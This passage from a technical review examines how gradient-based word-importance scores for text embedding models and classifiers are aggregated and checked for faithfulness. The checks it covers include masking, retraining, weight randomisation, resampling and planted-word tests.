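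The paper also objects that an earlier method, which deletes every copy of a word and recomputes the document's position, changes the document's meaning. This concern is fair, but deleting every copy can also reveal a repeated word's contribution when gradients understate it.

Liu and colleagues presented this work at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference, in October 2024, and it became the first part of Liu's 2026 dissertation, *Explaining and Steering Embedding Projections for Visual Analytics*. The group's next method uses the language model GPT-4o rather than gradients. In *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (2026), Liu, North and colleagues have GPT-4o describe clusters and outliers from summaries of the documents and their positions on the map. They argue that explaining how an algorithm computed a map leaves users to interpret it largely by themselves. Participants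 in their study found GPT-4o's descriptions more helpful than ones based on content alone, but the study did not include gradient word clouds.

### Keywords that survive retraining

A word can also reach a list because of an accident in training. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, addressed this by training the same classifier 100 times. They used 38,760 web documents in eight classes, including narrative, opinion, lyrics and how-to guides, and a classifier based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Each run had four steps:

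1. Split the documents at random, with about two thirds for training and one third for testing, and train a new classifier.
2. Compute integrated gradients for every correctly classified test document, and divide the token scores by their L2 norm.
3. Give each word the highest score among its pieces, and keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each document.
4. Average each word's scores within each class.

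They kept words selected in more than 60 of the 100 runs and ignored words found in five or fewer documents.

The words in each list clearly relate to their class. The top words for interactive discussion, for example, included "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". On average, 82 of a class's top 100 words appeared in no other class's top 100. The class of spoken texts had no stable words. The classifiers recognised this class poorly, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 26%, so an empty list was probably correct.

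An extended version of the study, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), shows how unreliable the lists were before filtering. For informational description, the top ten included "lollies", "verdant" and "especially", with average scores of 0.79 to 0.93, but each was selected in only one to three of the 100 runs. The first word to pass the threshold, now 70%, was "abstract", which ranked 45th with a score of 0.56 and was selected in 98 runs. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

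They take this as evidence that attributions vary greatly between runs, but much of this variation could come from how they averaged the scores. "Especially" is a common word, yet it had one of the highest averages though it was almost never selected. This makes sense if the average covers only documents in which the word reached the top 20 and leaves out its low scores elsewhere. Random splitting also makes rare words look unstable. A word found in a single document lands in the test third in only about 33 of the 100 runs, so it can't pass a 60% threshold even if every classifier ranks it first. With two documents the figure is about 55 runs, and with three it is about 70.

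The 2022 study also compared the lists with keywords from two simpler methods. One was a linear classifier trained on weighted word counts, using the same random splits. The other was TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in some texts and rare in the collection.

| Keywords from | Unique to their class | How much rarer they are outside their class | Keywords present in an average document of the class |
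|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R with integrated gradients | 82.6% | 44.3% | 10.1% |
| Linear classifier | 91.4% | 39.9% | 10.5% |
| TF-IDF | 29.9% | 43.9% | 10.4% |

The linear classifier's keywords were about as good and more stable. On average, each of its top 100 keywords appeared in 92% of runs, compared with 74% for XLM-R. The XLM-R lists contained somewhat fewer function words, 12.3% compared with 15.7%. All of these measures assess how well the keywords describe the classes. The linear classifier did well on them without using XLM-R's gradients, so a list can do well without reflecting what XLM-R relies on.

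Retraining is useful for studying how a kind of classifier behaves in general. But someone who uses a downloaded embedding model has one fixed set of weights, so a word that affects that model's output matters even if it would have no effect in 99 retrained versions. For a fixed model, it makes more sense to resample the documents.

### A procedure for an embedding model

None of these studies compared aggregation rules on an embedding model with known answers, so any recommendation has to rest mainly on the known distortions. The following procedure avoids most of them:

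1. Use one target for all the documents, such as similarity to the average embedding of one topic. Otherwise the scores answer different questions. If there is no natural second text, use the norm of the whole Jacobian.
2. Add the gradient vectors of all copies of a word in a document and take the length of the sum. (For the whole Jacobian, add the copies' Jacobians before taking the norm.) This corresponds to a change that one can test, replacing the word throughout the document. If the word has several pieces, do this for each piece and take the square root of the sum of the squares.
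3. Set aside documents whose scores are all close to zero. Even rounding errors have a highest value, and ranking would hide the problem.
4. Record which words are in the top 10% of each document. Ranks within a document do not depend on its length or on saturation at the output, so they need no scaling.
5. For every word found in at least 20 documents, compute the share of those documents in which it was in the top 10%. With 20 documents, the standard error of the share is at most 0.11, and with five it could be 0.22. Random scores would give every word a share of about 0.1.
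6. Print the number of documents next to the share, along with the mean score after dividing by each document's root mean square. A high share with a low mean suggests a word that is only just making the top 10%.
7. Repeat the calculation within each topic or cluster, and read a few occurrences of each top word to see whether they have the same meaning.

If the direction of a word's effect matters, the signed scores need a separate list, with the consistency ratio beside each mean. A TF-IDF list from the same documents is also useful for comparison. Words that rank high in the gradient list but not in the TF-IDF list are the most interesting to test, because word frequencies alone don't explain their high rank.

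## Checking whether the scores are right

A list of important words can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Zaman and Belinkov define plausibility as how consistent an explanation is with what people expect. Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the scores with words that people have marked as important.

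Scores can be faithful to the model even when they look implausible to a person. Ding and Koehn gave a small Transformer the words "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", and it correctly predicted that a singular verb would follow. The verb's subject is "fact", but all three gradient methods they tried gave the highest score to "recovery". The model may have relied on "recovery", which is also singular and stands closer to the verb. If so, those scores are faithful, and a method that scored "fact" highest would hide a flaw in the model.

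A list of topical words nearly always looks right, so with embedding models it is easy to mistake plausible scores for ones that reflect the model's reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so each check tests some consequence of it. The check also has to match what the score measures. A gradient norm, for example, measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's input vector. If removing the high-scoring words barely changes the output, that may mean only that the norm is a poor measure of contribution.

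### Removing words and embedding the text again

The most direct check is to remove a word and measure how far the embedding moves. *MDERank* (2021) uses this to find key phrases. It replaces each token in every occurrence of a phrase with a mask token, then embeds the document again. It ranks phrases by the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the original, lowest first.

The same procedure can check gradient scores:

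1. Embed the document.
2. For each word, mask all its copies and embed the document again.
3. Record the cosine shift, which is 1 minus the similarity between the two embeddings.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the shifts and the gradient scores.
5. Do the same for a random ranking and for a ranking by word rarity.

This takes one forward pass per distinct word. If the gradient's target was the similarity to a query $v$, step 3 should instead record the signed drop in that similarity, because a word can change the embedding a lot without changing its similarity to the query.

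The cosine shift has a simple connection to the Jacobian. Suppose the removal lengthens the pooled vector $e$ by $p$ along its own direction (a negative $p$ shortens it) and moves it sideways by a distance $s$. Then

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert e \rVert + p}{\sqrt{(\lVert e \rVert + p)^2 + s^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}, \qquad t = \frac{s}{\lVert e \rVert + p}.$$

For small $t$, the right-hand side is about $1 - t^2/2$. If $p$ is also small compared with $\lVert e \rVert$,

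$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{s^2}{2\lVert e \rVert^2} .$$

The shift in cosine similarity is about half the squared sideways movement divided by the vector's original squared length. For a vector of length 10 that gets shorter by 1 and moves sideways by 1, the formula gives 0.0050 and the exact value is 0.0061.

When token $i$'s input vector moves by a small $\delta$, $s/\lVert e \rVert$ is about $\lVert J_i\delta\rVert$, and the formula becomes $\tfrac12\lVert J_i\delta\rVert^2$, the expression that links self-similarity to the Jacobian. This removal test therefore checks the norm of the whole Jacobian more directly than it checks other gradient scores.

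Because the shift is a square, a word that moves the embedding twice as far produces four times the shift. This doesn't affect rankings, but it's better to take square roots before comparing the values themselves. The shift from removing several words also isn't generally the sum of their separate shifts. If two words each move the embedding sideways by the same distance, removing both produces four times the shift of removing one when the movements are in the same direction, and none when they are in opposite directions.

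Masking moves a token in one direction, from the word's vector to the mask's, while the Jacobian norm averages over all directions. If the norm is a poor match for the shifts measured by masking, one forward-mode pass can show whether this averaging is the cause. The pass computes $J_i\delta$, where $\delta$ is the mask's vector minus the word's. If $\lVert J_i\delta\rVert$ ranks the words as the measured shifts do, the first-order approximation works and averaging over directions caused the mismatch. Otherwise, the step is too long for the approximation, perhaps because of saturation.

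For a search system, a cosine shift matters only if it changes the results. In *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure*, Ghasvarianjahromi, Barr and colleagues (2026) study queries that randomly lose tokens in transmission. In their embedding setting, the system embeds the surviving tokens and picks the document with the highest cosine. Sending extra copies of the important tokens made retrieval more reliable. One can borrow their outcome measure by comparing how often the top document changes after masking the highest-scoring word and after masking a random one.

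### Unnatural inputs and redundant words

Masking half the words in a text produces an input unlike the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual, regardless of which words are masked. Madsen and colleagues point out that models like BERT usually train with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while removal tests mask up to 100%, and that fine-tuning may cause a model to lose its ability to handle the mask token. Deleting the words avoids the mask token but leaves ungrammatical text, moves later words to new positions and leaves fewer tokens to average in pooling.

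This objection applies less to masking one word at a time, since one mask in a 100-token text is well within the range used in BERT's pre-training. But masking a single word has little effect when other words carry the same information, and masking those words as a group makes the input less like the pre-training data again.

One response is to retrain the classifier on masked texts, so that they become normal inputs. ROAR ("remove and retrain"; Hooker and colleagues, 2019) masks the highest-scoring share of words in every text, trains a new classifier on the masked texts, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random masking. According to Madsen and colleagues, however, the test takes a lot of computation and measures the retrained model instead of the one in use. It also leaks the correct label, because the choice of masked words depends on the label for which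 the scores were computed.

Redundancy also distorts plain ROAR. If a dataset contains many synonyms, the new classifier learns from those that remain and stays accurate, which makes correct scores look wrong. The recursive version for text masks a small share of the words, recomputes the scores on the masked text, and repeats both steps. A word that scored low while its synonym was present can then score high. Studies using this version concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so testing a method on one model and task can't show that it is faithful in general.

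ROAR is poorly suited to embedding models because it requires retraining the model for every scoring method and every level of masking, and few people could repeat training on a billion text pairs that many times.

Madsen and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by fine-tuning the model once to handle masked text. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in each text of the other half. They then mask test texts step by step, recomputing the scores each time, and use a statistical test to check that the model's internal vectors still look normal. They count scores as faithful only if masking by score lowers performance more than random masking does. With RoBERTa classifiers on 16 datasets, this fine-tuning did not reduce performance on unmasked text.

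Including masked texts in an embedding model's training pairs could prepare it in a similar way, but some training objectives would bias the removal test. *MDERank* describes training an encoder to distinguish documents with key phrases masked from documents with other phrases masked. This makes the model familiar with masks, but it also trains the model to treat the supposed key phrases as important, so a removal test would partly reflect that training.

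In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) pre-trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked. The model therefore treats a masked position as a normal input that means "no information here". It scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, Steerling-8B generates text, and an existing embedding model would need further training to handle masked tokens this way.

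Removal tests can also be unfair when two methods remove different amounts. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in "soft" tests, which keep each token with a probability equal to its score. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods rank the tokens the same way, but the first keeps 1 token on average and the second keeps 1.8. The second may do better on a test of whether the kept tokens suffice just because it keeps more text.

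Their remedy raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

With $\pi = 0.45$, the first method needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes its scores identical to those of the second, so the test correctly treats the two as equal. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison over the whole range of $\pi$ and measure the area under the curve. On Llama and Mistral models, no method dominated the controlled test of whether the kept tokens suffice.

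A test that masks each method's top ten words needs a simpler version of this control. It should instead mask the same number of tokens for each method, because a scoring rule that favours words with many tokens will otherwise remove more of the text's tokens.

### Randomising the model

Some attribution methods give much the same scores whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, from the output layer down to the input. If the scores hardly change, they can't explain what the network learned.

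The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Gradient times input and integrated gradients fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of the photographed bird, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with the originals stayed high, but the correlation of their signed values dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

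Adebayo and colleagues say the outline persists because the input dominates the product of gradient and input. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces maps that look much like those from some of these methods. For text, the closest counterpart is ranking words by rarity or by the length of their input vectors.

A second test retrained the networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The gradients again changed substantially, but the gradient-times-input maps still followed the shape of a handwritten digit closely enough that an analyst could mistake them for real explanations.

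Passing these tests is only weak evidence that the scores are right. It shows only that the scores depend on the weights, and a meaningless number computed from the weights would depend on them too.

For text classifiers, Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies of each model from different random starting points and added five untrained copies. For each pair of copies, they compared the difference in internal activations with the difference in word scores. Good scores should differ more between models whose activations differ more. No method was best everywhere, though the gradient methods did well. Gradient scores reduced by averaging agreed with human markings about as poorly as scores from untrained models did, or worse.

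The randomisation test is easy to run on an embedding model. The first step is to randomise only the encoder layers and keep the trained word vectors. If the ranking of words barely changes, it comes mostly from what the trained and randomised models share, such as the word vectors and positions. Adebayo and colleagues' results are a reason to compare magnitudes and signed values separately.

### Comparing with the same model before similarity training

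Comparing the embedding model's scores with those from the BERT it was made from is a harder test than comparing them with those from a random network, because that BERT has been trained on language but not on the similarity task. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with integrated gradients in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*. For each token, they took the norm of the scores for all coordinates of the embedding and divided it by the sentence's average.

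They then tested how well these scores followed each word's information gain, which measures how much a word's presence changes the expected frequencies of the other words in its sentence. Information gain is small for "the", which can appear in a sentence about anything, and large for "NLP". The table shows results for 3,000 sentences. The slope is multiplied by 100 and shows how steeply the scores rise with information gain.

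| Before → after similarity training | Variation explained | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first token → SimCSE (unsupervised) | 0.0% → 32.4% | 0.2 → 17.3 |
| BERT, average → Sentence-BERT | 24.4% → 22.9% | 7.9 → 16.1 |
| RoBERTa, first token → SimCSE (unsupervised) | 2.0% → 29.7% | 5.0 → 17.5 |
| RoBERTa, average → Sentence-RoBERTa | 4.2% → 31.4% | 5.5 → 24.0 |
| MPNet, average → all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6% → 21.6% | −2.6 → 21.0 |

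In four of the five rows, similarity training created nearly all of the relationship. The scores therefore reflect something the models learned in that training, which is some of the best evidence of this kind for embedding models. Sentence-BERT is the exception because plain BERT with average pooling already favoured informative words. Training made that preference steeper but no more regular. Someone who saw only Sentence-BERT's list might credit similarity training with a pattern that was already there.

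Pre-training teaches BERT much that is useful for similarity, so agreement between the two versions isn't necessarily a fault. Kurita and colleagues used only a padding baseline and did not test models trained for retrieval. Information gain leaves more than two thirds of the variation in scores unexplained, which could be due to context or noise.

### Repeating the analysis and trying rankings that ignore the model

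A word list for a whole collection needs its own checks. Retraining from other seeds, as Rönnqvist and colleagues did, reveals results that are accidents of a single training run. A user with only one downloaded model can vary the choice of documents instead.

Resampling documents takes little compute, because the scores for each document already exist. One draws as many documents as the collection contains, with replacement, rebuilds the list of top words, and repeats this several hundred times. A word that makes the top 50 in 95% of the lists doesn't depend on a few documents. Near-identical documents should enter or leave a sample together, or a press release copied 30 times will count as 30 independent documents. Resampling can't detect a bias in the scoring rule, because a rule that always favours words with many pieces will favour them in every resampled list.

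When word lists describe groups of documents, such as topics, one can check them by shuffling the group labels among the documents. A real difference between groups should be larger than the differences that shuffling produces. If each of 10,000 words is tested separately at a 1% threshold, about 100 would pass by chance. It is safer to record the largest difference for any word in each shuffle and keep only words whose difference under the original labels exceeds 95% of those maxima. If the target is similarity to the group's average embedding, the gradients have to be recomputed after each shuffle because the average changes.

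This test is too easy to pass when the groups are clusters found in the same embeddings, because clustering separates documents whose embeddings differ. Scores can also pass just because a word is more common in one group. Comparing the word's scores only among documents that contain it removes that effect.

Simple rankings that ignore the model answer another question, namely whether the gradient was needed at all. Word frequency and input-vector length take no computation worth mentioning. For tf-idf, the formulas of Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues give

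$$\frac{c}{L}\,\log\frac{n+1}{n_w+1},$$

where the word occurs $c$ times in a text of $L$ words and appears in $n_w$ of the $n$ documents. In a collection of 1,000 documents, suppose 60 contain "asbestos" and all contain "the". Two mentions of "asbestos" in a 100-word text score 0.056, and "the" scores zero however often it occurs.

The gradient list may still be right if it correlates strongly with one of these rankings. Kurita and colleagues' results suggest that embedding models give rare, informative words more weight, so faithful scores should correlate with rarity. One test is to mask equal numbers of tokens from words that only the gradient list ranks highly and from words that only the tf-idf list ranks highly, then compare the cosine shifts. If the shifts are about the same size, the gradient has added nothing beyond word counts.

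### A planted-word test for an embedding model

The planted-word results come from classifiers, and the noun-matching task, the closest equivalent for similarity models, has no negative answers. A planted-word test for an embedding model could work like this:

1. Add ten codes ("#0" to "#9") and ten decoys to the vocabulary as new words.
2. Copy some training pairs and insert one code into each text. Set the desired similarity to 0.8 if the two codes match and 0.2 if they differ, whatever the rest of the texts mean.
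3. Insert the decoys at random, equally often into matching and non-matching pairs.
4. Fine-tune the embedding model on these copies together with the ordinary pairs.
5. On new texts, confirm that swapping a code changes the similarity by about 0.6 and that swapping a decoy barely changes it.
6. Compute the word scores and record how often the code ranks first and where the decoys rank.

Because the model embeds each text separately, it can meet the similarity targets only if the embedding contains information about the code. The decoys help detect scores that merely favour unusual words. They are as new and as rare as the codes, so such scores will rank them highly too. The target similarity for matching codes is 0.8 instead of 1 because the gradient of a cosine is zero at 1.

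We can also test the signs of the scores. In a pair with different codes, let $\delta$ be the matching code's vector minus the current code's vector. Swapping in the matching code would raise the similarity, so the predicted change $g_i \cdot \delta$ should be positive.

Small variations would check for failures that the classifier test left out. Inserting the same code twice would test redundancy, and using codes made of several existing word pieces would test the rules for joining pieces. Setting the desired similarities to 0.6 and 0.4 would make the codes only partly decisive, which is closer to how ordinary words work. The results would still describe the fine-tuned copy, and faithfulness varies with the model and the task. Passing therefore justifies some trust in a method on the original model, but its scores there still need a removal test.

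### How the methods compare, and where the checks disagree

Atanasova and colleagues made one of the broadest comparisons for text classifiers. They used the masking test, the human markings, the two consistency measures and a fifth measure, how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence. The table shows the average of the five measures for BERT, with each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Shapley sampling averages a word's effect over random combinations of the other words.

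| Score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Products $g_k x_k$, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Products $g_k x_k$, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Replacing one word with zeros | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |

Gradient scores reduced with the L2 norm did well throughout and took much less computation than the last three methods. But the average mixes faithfulness with plausibility, and Atanasova and colleagues found that a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. On film reviews, random scores beat three of the six methods, so the average can't be measuring correctness alone.

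Zaman and Belinkov's results show how much the choice of check matters. They tested word scores that explain the top prediction of BERT-type classifiers, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. Besides their translation test, they measured comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the top-scoring words) and sufficiency (the fall in the predicted class's probability when only those words remain).

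| Score | Translation ↑ | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ | Human markings ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.264 | 0.653 |
| Products, L2 norm | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.248 | 0.651 |
| Products, mean | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 | 0.395 |
| Length of a layer's activations | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.437 |
| Removing one word | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.547 |

Activation length, which did very well on translation, is also near the top on comprehensiveness but last on sufficiency. The two removal measures barely separate the methods. The standard deviation across all the methods tested was 0.01 for comprehensiveness, 0.02 for sufficiency and 0.25 for translation. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that noise from unnatural inputs hides the differences. The measures have different scales, so the standard deviations aren't directly comparable, but a test is weak if it gives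 gradients and activation lengths nearly the same score.

They also argue that removal tests unfairly favour methods that themselves remove words, since both rely on the same unnatural inputs. Even so, scoring words by removing them one at a time does worse than the gradient norm in both tables. In the study with masked fine-tuning, by contrast, Madsen and colleagues found that methods based on masking were generally more faithful than gradient methods once the classifier could handle masks. So part of the apparent advantage of gradients in the older comparisons may come from classifiers that handled missing words badly.

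A check on one model is weak evidence about larger or smaller versions of it, because even a small change to the model can alter the result. Ding and Koehn trained smaller language models to imitate larger ones and compared the word scores of the two. For the Transformer, the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.29 with the plain gradient and 0.57 to 0.69 with SmoothGrad. The smaller model may rely on different words to imitate the outputs, so a low correlation doesn't prove the scores wrong. But when they trained a recurrent network with one layer fewer to imitate the original, the share of synthetic gender sentences on which integrated gradients gave a plausible answer rose from 77% to 97%.

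Several checks on the same model are more informative than one. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) combines deletion, retraining from other seeds and random weights on a network that plans delivery routes. Capacity and demand constraints seemed to drive the baseline network's decisions when scored with the plain gradient, but time windows seemed to drive them when scored with integrated gradients. If two methods give different top words for a text embedding, the deletion test should decide between them before anyone interprets either list.

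### What a score can't establish by itself

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

The score alone doesn't determine whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Take two functions of one input, $f(t) = 4t - t^2$ and $g(t) = t$, both with baseline 0. Both equal 3 at $t = 3$, so completeness forces both scores to be 3, but a small increase in $t$ lowers $f$ and raises $g$.

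The theorem extends this to any two kinds of behaviour that a user might want to distinguish near the present input, such as "the output reacts to this feature" and "it doesn't". Consider any rule that decides between them from the score alone. Let the detection rate be its lowest chance of reporting the behaviour among the models that have it, and the false-alarm rate its highest chance of reporting it among the models that don't. Then

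$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate},$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously within an interval around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside that interval.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Networks of moderate size built from rectifier units satisfy this.

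For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both, by changing the function outside the interval to produce that score. The proof doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which doesn't depend on distant points. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly separates features that matter from features that don't when the changes are small enough.

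The result concerns the worst case among all possible models, and the methods might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test of whether the output reacts to a feature or in which direction. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

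Given the theorem, a high integrated-gradients score in a word list doesn't prove that a slight change of wording would change the embedding. The theorem doesn't cover replacing the word with the baseline, because the baseline then lies inside the range of interest. This may partly explain why integrated gradients did well in masking tests on retrievers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic result from simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups instead, which would also suit synonyms.

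Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. In one of their examples, checking ten features with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 evaluations. Text often needs fewer evaluations, because a user usually cares about a few specific replacements. Trying ten substitutes for each word of a 100-word document takes 1,001 forward passes, which a six-layer embedding model can finish quickly.

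### Which check detects which failure

| Check | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human markings | Scores nobody could make sense of | Sensible-looking words that the model ignores |
| Masking one word at a time | Saturated single words; long steps where the gradient misleads | Redundant words |
| Masking all copies or a group of synonyms | Redundancy | Effects of unnatural input, mistaken for importance |
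| Masking in order of score, against random order | A ranking no better than chance | Errors among the lower-ranked words |
| Random weights | Scores that come from the input or the architecture | Wrong scores that still depend on the weights |
| Same BERT before similarity training | Patterns that similarity training didn't create | Errors common to both versions |
| Other training seeds | Accidents of one training run | Biases of the scoring method |
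| Resampled documents | Words that depend on a few texts | Any bias that affects every sample |
| Shuffled group labels | Chance differences between groups | Differences in word frequency alone |
| Frequency, tf-idf or vector length | A gradient list that adds nothing to a simple count | Noise in the words unique to the gradient list |
| Planted words | Wrong reduction, sign or rule for joining pieces | Failures on words with weak or diffuse influence |
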